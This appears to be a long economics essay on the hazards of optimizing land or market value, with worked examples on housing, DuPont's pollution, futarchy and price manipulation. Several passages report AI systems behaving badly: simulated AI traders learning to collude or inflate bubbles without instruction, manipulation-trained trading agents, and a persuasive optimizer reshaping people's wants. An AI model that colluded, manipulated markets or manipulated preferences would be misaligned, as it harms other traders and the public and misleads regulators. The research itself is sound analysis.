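All of these arguments assume that people decide what to pay. Software agents may soon do much of the buying, and then prices will depend on how well the agents understand their users. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is a small part of a large market and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero, but may not if the agents share a bias or somebody else can manipulate them.

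Suppose most home buyers in a region use agents built on the same AI model, which overvalues living near a railway station by $10,000. Houses near stations could then sell for up to $10,000 too much, although no family asked for a station. A council that maximized land value would build more stations, and the higher prices near each one would look like evidence that people wanted it. The more similar the agents are, the less their errors cancel out, even if there are millions of them.

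Hadfield and Koh describe a more drastic way production could go wrong, based on a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are faulty and copy themselves too often, and nobody can reliably tell them from the good ones. Over time the faulty machines take over, until the economy makes only machines and people consume nothing. Every market still works and every machine still has a price, so measured asset values could be high even when no people are left to benefit.

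If AI systems can own assets, a higher price may not mean that any person benefits. Suppose a family bids $300,000 for a plot of land, and an AI system that runs a business bids $500,000 to fill it with computers. If people own the business, the higher bid suggests that at least some people expect to gain. If the system keeps the profit and spends it on more computers, nobody may gain. A land-value optimizer would sell to the system in both cases, because the price is the same.

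The answer depends partly on whether the AI system's own interests count. The first welfare theorem of economics holds that, under strict conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that this depends on who "anyone" includes, and distinguishes tools, which have no welfare, from delegates that choose on a person's behalf and from AI systems whose own welfare counts. If a delegate pursues something other than what its user wants, the theorem holds only if somebody accounts for the difference. An outcome that is efficient when AI systems' welfare counts can also be wasteful when it doesn't. Perrier doesn't claim that any present system has welfare, only that the theorem can't be applied until we decide whose welfare counts.

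In a second paper under the same title, Perrier considers the theorem that a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. This can fail if an AI system's preferences change with its circumstances, because markets then have no fixed set of wants to satisfy. It can also fail if AI systems change what people want. An optimizer that was good at persuasion could raise the value of a town's land by making people long to live there, and buyers would be paying what the land was now worth to them.

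## How can values be raised by scarcity or by shifting costs?

Owners can make an asset more valuable by supplying less of what people need, or by leaving others to bear some of the costs. Either can work even if nobody expects a worse future and buyers know exactly what they are getting.

### A shortage of homes

Suppose 1,000 households want to live in a town. The keenest would pay almost $1,000 a month for a home, the next $1 less, and so on. If the town has Q homes, the rent that fills them all is P = 1,000 − Q. A home costs $200 a month to provide, including repairs and interest on construction costs. The farmland around the town is plentiful and has almost no other use.

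If anyone may build, builders add homes until the rent falls to $200, which happens at 800 homes. Land then earns nothing. Residents value their homes at $600 a month on average and pay $200, so together they are $320,000 a month better off. A council that maximizes land value would instead choose the number of permits that makes land rent highest:

land rent = (P − 200)Q = (800 − Q)Q

| Homes permitted | Monthly rent | Total land rent | Residents' surplus | Total surplus |
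|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | $200 | $0 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| 600 | $400 | $120,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $160,000 | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| 200 | $800 | $120,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |

The council permits 400 homes. At a discount rate of 5%, the land is then worth $38.4 million, but it would have been worth nothing if building were unrestricted. The landowners' whole gain comes from the 400 households who still live in the town, who each pay $400 a month more. The other 400 households have to live somewhere they like less. Together they would have been $80,000 a month better off in the town, and nobody receives that money.

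Brueckner's theorem about efficient parks doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a fixed number of homes. The council can profit from a shortage only because the town offers something that other towns lack. Counting buildings as well as land, as Hanson's 1996 proposal does, would help only a little. Total rent, (1,000 − Q)Q, is highest at 500 homes.

### Prices and building costs in American cities

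In the example, the gap between the rent and the cost of a home reveals the shortage. The economists Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko have spent more than twenty years looking for such gaps in American cities. In a 2018 article, they started from the cost of constructing a house, assumed that land would make up 20% of the combined cost where building is easy, and added 17% for the builder's overheads and profit:

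minimum profitable cost = 1.17 × construction cost / 0.8 = 1.4625 × construction cost

A house that costs $200,000 to construct should sell for about $292,500 once land and a normal profit for the builder are included. If it sells for $600,000, something is keeping builders from supplying more houses, and Glaeser and Gyourko usually blame regulation.

A blog post, Fresh Economic Thinking's *Ed Glaeser*, calls this method absurd because it implies that every house in every unregulated city would sell for the same multiple of its construction cost. Location may indeed explain part of the gap, because many people want a short commute, which would make land near the center of a large city expensive under any rules. An earlier study by Glaeser, Gyourko and Raven Saks avoids this problem by looking at Manhattan, where a developer can add apartments without extra land by making a new building one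 floor taller. Apartments there sold for more than twice what it cost to add them, and the study attributed the difference to limits on building.

The gap between home prices and production costs has since spread to more cities. Glaeser and Gyourko write in *America's Housing Supply Problem* that the United States would have 15 million more homes if its housing stock had grown as fast from 2000 to 2020 as it did from 1980 to 2000. A later version, *America's Housing Affordability Crisis and the Decline of Housing Supply* (2025), notes that homes in cities such as Miami and Phoenix used to sell for little more than they cost to produce. These cities now build much less, and their housing markets are starting to resemble those of New York and Los Angeles.

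Other economists doubt that regulation explains why some cities became so much more expensive than others. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, compared cities that economists rate as easy or hard to build in. Between 2000 and 2020, a given rise in income went with the same growth in prices, homes and population in both kinds of city. The pattern also held for rents and for data going back to 1980. The usual view predicts that when incomes grow, the easy cities will add more homes and the hard ones will see higher prices.

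The economist Salim Furth objected that a city's total income depends on its housing supply, because building more homes attracts more workers. Louie and colleagues reject this in *Response to Furth* (2025), and their main paper finds the same pattern with income per person. They suggest that relaxing regulation may not make housing more affordable. They don't claim that supply is irrelevant, but they argue in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that the measured differences between cities don't matter because supply behaves much the same way everywhere.

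Their evidence weakens the case that zoning explains why San Francisco is more expensive than Atlanta, but it is less relevant to whether a council could raise rents by banning construction. If most cities had become about equally restrictive, comparing them would reveal little about the effect of restrictions, though this explains the results going back to 1980 less convincingly. Hilber's evidence from Massachusetts and England also suggests that local limits raise prices. But today's zoning boards weigh traffic, views and neighbors' objections, and don't try to find the number of homes that would make land most expensive.

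### Where the gains in share prices came from

The owners of a firm can also gain at the expense of its employees. A rough formula for the total value of a country's shares is:

share value = output × owners' share of output × price per dollar of earnings

If companies produce $1 trillion a year, owners keep 10% of that as profit, and investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, the shares are worth $2 trillion. If owners instead keep 15% because employees are paid $50 billion a year less, the shares are worth $3 trillion, even though the companies produce no more than before.

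In *How the Wealth Was Won*, Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025) found that the value of American corporate shares per person, after inflation, grew by 7.2% a year from 1989 to 2017, multiplying about sevenfold. They attribute 40% of the increase to shareholders receiving a larger part of what companies produced, mostly at the expense of employees' pay. They attribute another 25% to economic growth, 21% to a lower price of risk and 14% to lower interest rates. From 1952 to 1988, share values grew only a third as much, but economic growth accounted for essentially all of the increase.

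The 40% estimate is much less certain than it looks. In a 2019 version of the research, Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald put it at 54%, using only companies outside finance. When owners receive a larger share of output, stock prices rise much only if investors expect that larger share to last, so the estimate depends on what the model assumes about investors' expectations. The estimated contribution of economic growth was nearly the same in the earlier version, at 24%. By either estimate, about three-quarters of the rise in stock values came from something other than economic growth.

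This doesn't prove that American companies made the country worse off. Employees may receive a smaller part of output because unions are weaker, a few firms dominate their industries, or machines do more of the work. Using more machines can also make goods cheaper. But an optimizer that maximized share values would have no reason to distinguish between these causes. Counting every asset in the country wouldn't help, because nobody can buy a share in an employee's future pay, so the employees' loss wouldn't lower the total.

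### DuPont's decision in 1984

A firm can also shift costs to people who don't know they are bearing them. From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon, the coating on nonstick pans. Its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew.

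By 1984, DuPont's staff knew that PFOA was toxic, that it didn't break down in the environment and that it built up in human blood. The company had moved women out of the PFOA unit after two of seven babies born to exposed workers had eye or nostril defects. Employees then quietly collected tap water from nearby towns and found PFOA in it. In May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to choose between giving up PFOA, incinerating the emissions, and carrying on as before. The medical and legal departments favored giving it up. The executives chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled its production.

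The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $18.8 million in 1984 present value. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to health from continuing without it at $369 million, almost twenty times as much. Their estimate is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the closest water districts and leaves out damage to the environment.

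For shareholders, the cost of polluting was the penalties rather than the harm. DuPont eventually paid around $1.1 billion, but it paid most of this in 2005 and 2017. At the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984, and all the penalties together were worth about $100 million. If p is the chance of having to pay them, leaving out the incinerator is the better choice for shareholders when:

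p × $100 million < $18.8 million, or p < 19%

At a 10% chance, for example, doing without the incinerator would have gained shareholders about $8.8 million and cost the neighbors at least $369 million.

Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance of DuPont having to pay was probably below 19%, because several unlikely things had to happen first. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers wrote frank emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people who were not yet ill to sue for the cost of medical checks. The plaintiffs' lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take part in a health study, which eventually linked PFOA to the six diseases. If each of these events had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all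 four was about 6%.

That argument is weaker than it seems. Any detailed history looks improbable afterwards, and DuPont might have been caught another way. Shapira and Zingales also leave reputational damage out of their 19% calculation, and they can't establish what odds the executives had in mind. The documents don't clearly show a conscious decision to harm anyone. But a manager who cared only about shareholders could plausibly have made the same choice. Adding the value of nearby land to the target would have made little difference, because home buyers hadn't heard of PFOA.

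### Profits in fish and profits in bread

DuPont's managers could compare their options in dollars because nothing the company did would noticeably change what a dollar could buy. An optimizer that controls a large part of an economy can't assume this, so the instruction to maximize market value has no single meaning for it.

A firm's most profitable plan can depend on the choice of numeraire, the good in which all prices are expressed. For a small firm, the choice makes no difference. If a loaf of bread costs two fish, a bakery that can earn 100 fish from one plan or 80 from another can earn the equivalent of 50 loaves or 40, and the first plan is better either way. But if the plans lead to different prices for bread, the bakery has to convert each profit at a different rate, and the ranking can change. Jean Gabszewicz and Jean-Philippe Vial pointed out this problem in 1972.

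Suppose an island has one bakery. Each loaf costs one fish to make, and at a price of P fish the islanders buy 100 × (9 − P) loaves.

| Price of a loaf, in fish | Loaves sold | Profit in fish | Profit in loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 4 | 500 | 1,500 | 375 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,600 | 320 |

A manager who counts profits in fish maximizes them by charging five fish, while one who counts in loaves does so by charging three. If the manager measures profits in baskets of one loaf and one fish, the best price is about 3.47 fish. Counting in dollars still requires someone to choose which goods to use when adjusting for inflation. Similarly, if the council of the town with too few homes measured land rent by the number of homes the rent could pay for, it would permit about 553 homes instead of 400.

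*The Price Normalisation Problem in General Equilibrium Models with Oligopoly Power* (Willenbockel, 2004) cites examples in which almost any feasible production plan can be an equilibrium under some choice of numeraire. The problem is tiny for ordinary firms, though. Willenbockel compared a monopolist that ignores its effect on the rest of the economy with one that accounts for this effect and also considers its shareholders' interests as consumers. The first charged only 1.5% more than the second when the monopoly accounted for 3% of consumer spending, but 30% more when it accounted for about half.

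### The real wealth of shareholders

Dierker and Grodal (1999), in *The price normalization problem in imperfect competition*, proposed a goal that doesn't depend on the numeraire. Shareholders want profits because of what they can buy with them, so the firm should look at what its shareholders actually buy. A price maximizes their real wealth if no other price would let them, as a group, afford everything they now buy and have something left over. In symbols, the price P* must satisfy, for every other price P:

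cost at P of what shareholders buy at P* ≥ shareholders' total wealth at P

Suppose the bakery's shareholders buy 40% of its bread. At a price of four fish, they buy 200 loaves. Raising the price to five would increase profits by 100 fish, but the shareholders would pay 200 fish more for the same 200 loaves. Lowering it to three would save them 200 fish on bread but reduce profits by 300. Four is the best price for them, and counting in loaves instead of fish would not change that. At the best price, a small increase adds as much to profits as to the shareholders' bread bill.

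If the shareholders bought no bread, they would want a price of five fish, as does the manager who counts in fish. If they bought all the bread, they would want a price of one fish, the cost of making a loaf. The bakery would then earn no profit, and its shares would be worth nothing. Similarly, if the households who want to live in the town owned its land in equal shares, they would be best off as a group if the town had 800 homes and its land were worthless.

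This goal is practical because a firm needs to know only what its shareholders buy in total, not how much they enjoy it. Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2000), in *Objectives of an Imperfectly Competitive Firm*, examine whether the goal also serves shareholders well. They call a decision efficient for shareholders if no other decision would produce a total that somebody could, in principle, divide to make every shareholder better off. Under a technical condition on the shareholders' combined surplus, the efficient decisions are exactly the ones that maximize real wealth. Without that condition, a firm can have several decisions that maximize real wealth and none that is efficient.

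Nobody divides the total this way, so some shareholders may still lose, as Derek would if Amartya could pay for his book but didn't. People who own no shares don't count. When the shareholders buy 40% of the bread, the price of four fish is right for them, but the other islanders pay four times what a loaf costs to make. Applied to DuPont, the goal would have included the health of the plant's neighbors only if they owned shares in the company.

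### Competition and the law

A defender of market value can reply that these are old problems with known remedies, since competition stops firms and towns from creating shortages and the law makes polluters pay. Many experts find this convincing. Shapira and Zingales cite a 2022 survey in which 47% of leading financial economists said profit maximization does not significantly harm outsiders and 30% said it does.

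Competition does help in the housing example. Suppose three towns offer homes that the same 1,000 households consider equally good. Each council maximizes its own town's land rent, taking the others' permits as given. If the other two have 400 homes between them, a council that permits q homes collects (400 − q)q, which is highest when q is 200. The three towns therefore have 600 homes in total, and the rent is $400 instead of $600. With more towns, the total would get closer to 800.

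An optimizer in charge of all three towns would go back to 400 homes. Land rent would rise by $40,000 a month, and total surplus would fall by $60,000. The same thing would happen without a merger if the councils all followed the same software's advice. For an optimizer that runs one town, taking over the other two may well be the most profitable move.

The law also restrained DuPont eventually, but the company had some influence over how strict the law was. DuPont and other chemical companies lobbied over the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which presumed that chemicals already in use, including PFOA, were safe unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk, and most of that evidence was in the companies' own files. When DuPont found more PFOA near its plant than its own guideline of 1 part per billion allowed, it adopted a guideline of 150 parts per billion. In 1991, its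 executives turned down a request to study the effects of exposure, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". DuPont later hired two former senior officials of the Environmental Protection Agency to deal with regulators. A state regulator who had signed an agreement with DuPont went to work for the consultants the company hired to carry it out.

DuPont is a single case, and Shapira and Zingales don't claim that it is typical. They chose it partly because a company with such a good reputation seemed unlikely to behave this way. But other companies appear to have withheld information too. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties in 1991 for late reports of chemical risks, companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

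Concealment can be profitable. If the chance of paying the $100 million is 30%, the expected penalty is $30 million, and building the incinerator for $18.8 million is cheaper. But if lobbying and secrecy can reduce the chance to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $10 million, and the company saves money by not building the incinerator as long as it spends less than $8.8 million on them. Larger fines don't necessarily solve this. If the penalty were $300 million, each percentage point off the chance of paying it would be worth $3 million instead of $1 million. Shapira and Zingales warn that harsher penalties can give companies more reason to hide what they know.

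A government with a valuation target could change the law itself, so it wouldn't need to lobby or hide anything. If it abolished a polluter's liability, the polluter's shares would immediately rise in value by the expected penalty, while any harm that home buyers hadn't noticed wouldn't reduce the total valuation.

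## Can the price be manipulated when decisions depend on it?

A price can move when nothing about the asset has changed, because somebody has spread a rumor, timed an announcement well or traded a lot. This matters more when a government or company acts on the price, since whoever moves the price then also influences the decision. Even if everyone is honest, traders who expect a decision will factor it into what they pay, which can make the price a poor guide to whether the decision is needed.

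### Rescues that hide bad news

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies this problem in a market where no one cheats. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $60 if its loans are doing badly and $40 if they are doing terribly. A regulator can rescue the bank, which adds $20 to the value of each share. Rescues are costly, so the regulator wants one only in the terrible case. Traders know how the loans are doing. The regulator doesn't, so it looks at the share price.

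If traders expect the regulator to rescue only banks with terrible loans, they will pay $60 for a share in either kind of bank, because a share is worth $60 with bad loans and no rescue, and $40 + $20 with terrible loans and a rescue. The regulator then can't tell from the price which banks have terrible loans. If it rescues every bank priced at $60, shares in a bank with merely bad loans are worth $80, so $60 is the wrong price for them. If it rescues none of these banks, shares in a bank with terrible loans are worth only $40. No set of prices is consistent with both rational traders and a sensible regulator. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, because dealers would lose money at any price they quoted.

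A council that repaired whatever lowered land values could have the same problem. Buyers who expected it to fix a failing drain would pay full price for the houses above it, so the council would not learn from prices that the drain was failing.

The regulator can still use the share price if it also has a good estimate of its own. In this example, inspectors can tell $40 from $60 if their estimates are always less than $10 from the true value, which is half the effect of a rescue. If they only just meet this standard, the model also allows outcomes with too many rescues. A market in bets on whether a rescue will happen would help too, since a share price of $60 together with a near-certain rescue suggests terrible loans. So prices can supplement inspections but not replace them, which weakens one of the main reasons to use a valuation as a target.

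Traders also have less reason to act on bad news if they expect someone to fix the problem. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) find that informed investors avoid large trades when the news is bad, because an intervention makes their information less valuable. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government can sometimes do better by committing in advance to rely less on market prices.

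### Profiting from a cancelled project

*Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) shows that a trader who knows nothing about a company can make money if its managers pay attention to the share price. Suppose a company's existing business is worth $100 a share, and it is considering a project that is equally likely to add $30 a share or lose $20. If the managers go ahead without learning more, the shares are worth $105 on average. If trading reveals which kind of project it is, they go ahead only if it is good, and the average is $115. Nobody knows whether any trader has this information, so the shares might sell for $110.

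A speculator with no information borrows shares and sells them at about $110, planning to buy them back later. She then sells more, and the price falls. The managers take the heavy selling as a sign that somebody knows the project is bad, and they cancel it. The shares are now worth $100, so she makes about $10 on each share she sold at the start. The company has given up a project worth $5 a share on average.

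If she instead bought at $110 and her buying persuaded the managers to go ahead, she would typically lose money, because the shares would be worth only $105 on average. An uninformed trader can therefore profit by stopping projects but not by starting them. Goldstein and Guembel see this as a justification for restricting short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares.

This manipulation works only if the decision about the project is close and its outcome uncertain, or if the managers expect to learn a lot from the market. The result comes from a model, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen. Managers who suspect manipulation can at least ignore the price, unlike a government or a DAO that has bound itself to follow the market.

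### A stadium that the town builds only in good times

Futarchy relies on pairs of prices, each based on trades that count only if a certain decision is made. These prices can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. Suppose a town's land will be worth $1,100 million if the local economy booms and $900 million if it slumps. A stadium would lower either figure by $5 million. The council will decide next year, and everyone expects it to build the stadium in a boom and not in a slump. Trades that depend on the stadium being built will count only in a boom, so their price is $1,095 million. Trades that depend on it not being built will count only in a slump, so their price is $900 million. The stadium therefore appears to add $195 million to the value of the land, although it would reduce that value by $5 million.

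These prices forecast what land will be worth if people learn that the town has built a stadium, but the council needs to know what building one would do to land values. Statisticians write the first quantity as E[M | P] and the second as E[M | do(P)], and Hanson's rule uses the first. This objection dates back at least to *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which describes a society that makes a wrong decision for this reason.

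The blogger Dynomight revived the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, using the example of whether Tesla's board should fire Elon Musk. Even if a new chief executive would be slightly better, traders might expect the share price to be lower if Musk were fired, because the firing would suggest that the chair of the board had come to hate him and might do the company further harm.

Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision itself, and gives an example with two coins. A contract on each coin pays $1 if it lands heads, but only the coin with the more expensive contract will be flipped, and buyers of the other contract get their money back. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader should pay at most $0.60 for coin A's contract. She may pay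 more for coin B's, because other traders may find out which kind of coin it is. If it always lands heads, they will bid up the price and she will win $1. If it always lands tails, they will let the price fall and she will get a refund. Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as a low price cancels the bets.

A reader replied that this reasoning holds only for bids that don't decide the outcome. If coin B is about to be chosen and nobody has learned anything new about it, its contract is an ordinary bet with a 59% chance of paying out, and traders should sell it at any higher price. This seems right, and it suggests that a market can still pick the better option when its prices for unlikely options are badly wrong. But the argument assumes that traders know when the decision is near and have enough money to change it.

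Hanson considers the problem manageable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he writes that he has discussed it since 1999, and that it arises only if new information comes out after traders set the prices and then influences the decision. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this problem alone would be enough to cripple futarchy. When Dynomight pressed Hanson on whether prices converge to the causal estimate, Hanson answered that they converge to the most profitable one, and that this is the one to use. That answer doesn't settle the stadium case, where the most profitable estimates are $1,095 million and $900 million.

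Hanson's practical remedies are more convincing. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends making the moment of decision clear, measuring prices over a short period that everyone knows about, and paying more for information just beforehand so that little new information appears during the measurement. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the system would otherwise accept. This is less harmful than randomly adopting changes that look bad, though the town still loses some changes it wants.

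The lottery's effect on the estimate depends on when bets on "no stadium" count. Suppose the lottery blocks one stadium in twenty during booms. If these bets count only when the lottery has blocked a stadium, they are worth $1,100 million, and the stadium correctly appears as a loss of $5 million. If they also count in slumps, and booms and slumps are equally likely, they are worth only about $910 million, and the stadium still looks like a large gain. Traders also gain little from researching bets that rarely count.

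The bias is therefore most serious when officials will learn something that traders don't yet know. Letting the market decide at a fixed moment removes much of the bias but also makes manipulating the price more rewarding. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how the author of a proposal can push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating value to match.

### Inflated values in a zoning dispute

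Hanson found a simple way to manipulate his own zoning scheme, which adds up the gains and losses that owners declare. In the earlier example, the empty lot is worth $400,000, or $460,000 with permission to open a bar. If the bar would cost each of the ten neighbors $8,000, honest declarations add up to $60,000 − $80,000 = −$20,000, so the city refuses. But if the owner declares $500,000 with permission, the sum is +$20,000 and the city agrees. The owner can lower the declaration a week later, having paid about $15 in tax on the extra $40,000 at a rate of 2%. The risk of a forced sale doesn't deter the owner, because the buyer would have to pay $40,000 more than the lot is worth.

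Hanson proposes ignoring the declarations and using the price of claims on each property's future taxes. If the lot is worth $460,000 with permission, its owner will pay $9,200 a year in tax, and at a discount rate of 5% a claim on those payments is worth $184,000. Without permission, the claim is worth $160,000. The bar adds $24,000 to the price of the lot's claims and takes $3,200 from each neighbor's. The total falls by $8,000, so the city refuses permission. A week of inflated declarations adds only $15 in taxes, so it hardly affects what traders will pay.

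The owner could instead buy the claims to push up their price. Hanson thinks this would usually fail, because such claims are easy to create and speculators would sell more of them to anyone who overpaid. But few people would follow the market for one lot's taxes, even with the subsidies Hanson proposes. The owner stands to gain $60,000 and needs to raise the price by only a little over $8,000, so stopping the owner depends on somebody noticing and having enough money to sell more claims.

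### Executives with shares to sell

The best evidence that people manipulate prices they are judged by concerns company executives. Much of their pay is in shares that they can't sell until a set date, when the shares "vest". Boards usually fix these dates years in advance, so the timing is unlikely to depend on the company's current prospects. If executives behave differently when shares vest, the chance to sell is probably the reason.

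The economist Alex Edmans and his colleagues Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen reported in 2017 that American companies increased spending on research and other investment more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest. These companies were also more likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts by a narrow margin. Cutting research raises this year's profit, and the products lost as a result would have come later.

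Executives also time the release of news. In 2018, Edmans and three colleagues found that companies released about 20% more discretionary news in months when the chief executive's shares vested, and less in the months just before and after. The increase was only in good news. Share prices rose briefly, and the executives sold soon afterwards. The price can rise this way without any change in the company, which may only have moved the announcement of a contract by a few weeks.

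A 2022 study by Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang found that companies were more likely to buy back their own shares and to announce takeovers of other companies when more of their executives' shares were vesting. Returns to shareholders were then lower over the two to three years after the buybacks and the four years after the takeovers. The executives tended to sell their own shares, which they would presumably have kept if they had bought back the company's shares because they were cheap.

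The good news, the quick sales and the poor later returns are consistent with executives cutting research to raise the share price before selling, though they don't prove that any particular cut was a mistake, since some research is wasteful. An optimizer judged by a share price on a known date would have the same incentive, even if it had no shares to sell.

### AI traders that learn to collude

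Software may soon set prices as well as act on them. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether AI traders compete in a simulated market. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $130, while everyone else thinks it is worth $100, and each share they order raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each orders 1,000 shares, the price rises to $120 and each earns $10,000. If they hold back and order 750 each, the price rises only to $115 and each earns $11,250. But either one could then earn about $12,700 by ordering 1,125 shares while the other still orders 750. Human traders usually need an explicit agreement to keep holding back.

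The simulated traders were programs that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, ending each run once neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row. On average, the programs earned more than competing traders would, but less than a perfect cartel would.

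The programs came to collude in different ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, each program learned that a large order would push the price past a certain point, after which the other would trade aggressively and both would earn less. When there was a lot, the programs colluded by mistake. A large order sometimes coincided with bad luck and lost a lot of money, so the program stopped placing such orders and never learned that they were usually profitable. But it repeated actions that had been lucky until its estimates of them were accurate. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which happened to benefit them both. Dou and colleagues call the first outcome "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

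Either way, prices carry less information. In the example, competing traders move the price two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value, while colluding traders move it only halfway. A government that relied on the colluders' price would be worse informed, even though no trader had tried to mislead it.

More capable programs can also create bubbles. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) simulates traders that plan ahead in a market where other investors buy whatever has been rising. For example, good news might raise an asset's true value from $100 to $110. The planners buy until the price passes $110, the trend followers push it to $125, and the planners sell to them on the way back down. This is harder than ordinary collusion, because each planner gains by selling first once the bubble is large, and if no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing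 a planner that cheats. The programs still learned to do it, without communicating, when trend following was strong enough. MetaDAO bases its decisions on prices averaged over a few days, so a bubble would need to last only that long to change a decision. In the simulations in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Zheng, 2026), programs trained to manipulate caused fewer episodes of market stress than other programs did, but their episodes lasted longest.

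Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that such experiments are a good guide to real markets because the programs can't distinguish the two. That is true of a Q-learning table, but a trader built on a language model might well recognize a simulation. A bigger limitation is that the collusion experiments mostly used two identical programs. Real markets have many different traders, and one with a better method could disrupt the collusion. Dou and colleagues reply that many firms may build on the same underlying models. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports a warning about collusion from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Goldstein points out that collusion cases usually rely on evidence that traders communicated or intended to collude, and these programs did neither.

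### Do other traders correct the price?

The usual defense of markets is that traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price. Somebody who pushes a share's price from $100 to $120 without a reason is offering $20 a share to anyone who knows it is worth $100 and sells. The more money manipulators lose this way, the more others can earn by becoming informed, so manipulators could even make prices more accurate. Peck, in *A Battle of Informed Traders and the Market Game Foundations*, gives a theoretical example in which informed traders try to push a price in opposite directions and the price still reveals the truth.

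In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested whether traders could manipulate a price. Volunteers traded an asset after each received partial information about its value, and the experimenters paid some of them extra if its price was high. These traders bid higher, but the others expected this and adjusted the prices at which they would trade, so prices were as accurate as they were without the extra payments.

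Later experiments have been less reassuring. In 2013, Porter, Cary Deck and Shengle Lin found that manipulators with more money and a stronger motive could destroy a market's ability to combine information and mislead the people who relied on it. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, where people trade with play money. The effects on prices faded but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move, so a market in claims on one lot's taxes, which would probably have few traders, would be easier to manipulate.

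Conditional markets have a further weakness because they cancel the trades if the manipulation succeeds. Suppose a proposal would raise a DAO's token from $1.00 to $1.10, and an opponent sells "pass" tokens until their price falls to $0.95. If the price stays there, the DAO rejects the proposal and the opponent loses nothing. Informed traders who bought at $0.95 get their money back but make no profit. They profit only if together they buy enough to push the price back above $1.00. The proposal then passes, and the opponent loses up to $0.15 on each token. An opponent with more money than all of these traders combined can therefore block the proposal at almost no cost.

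## Do the failures grow as the optimizer gets stronger?

Suppose a town employs 100 people. Some do work that raises land values, such as repairing streetlights, and the others do work that home buyers ignore, such as visiting old people who live alone. Both kinds of work do good, but each extra worker adds less than the one before:

total benefit = √(workers on priced services) + √(workers on unpriced services)

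Land values reflect only the first term. The town starts with 20 people on priced services, and a council that wants higher land values gradually moves everyone else onto them.

| Priced services | Unpriced services | Benefit reflected in land values | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Land values rise throughout the 80 transfers. The first 30 also make people better off, but the next 30 undo that benefit, and the last 20 leave the town worse off than it was at the start. A council aiming at land values would do well if it stopped after 30 transfers, but it would have no warning that it should stop.

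### When everything draws on the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that something like this happens under fairly general conditions. In its model, people care about several things that all draw on the same limited resources, and the optimizer's goal includes only some of them. If the optimizer reaches a point where it can't improve its score, everything the goal leaves out has fallen to its lowest possible level. If an omitted thing were still above its minimum, the optimizer could raise its score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources for something the goal includes.

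The harm depends on how far the omitted things can fall and whether anything can make up for them. In the town, the total never falls below 10, because better lighting partly compensates for the lost visits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit if the omitted thing can fall far enough and the available resources can't buy enough of anything else to keep making up for its loss. The second condition seems realistic for most things people need, since no amount of street lighting can replace drinking water.

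They illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the system's goal. Whichever two they choose, the total rises or holds up for a while, then falls below its starting level.

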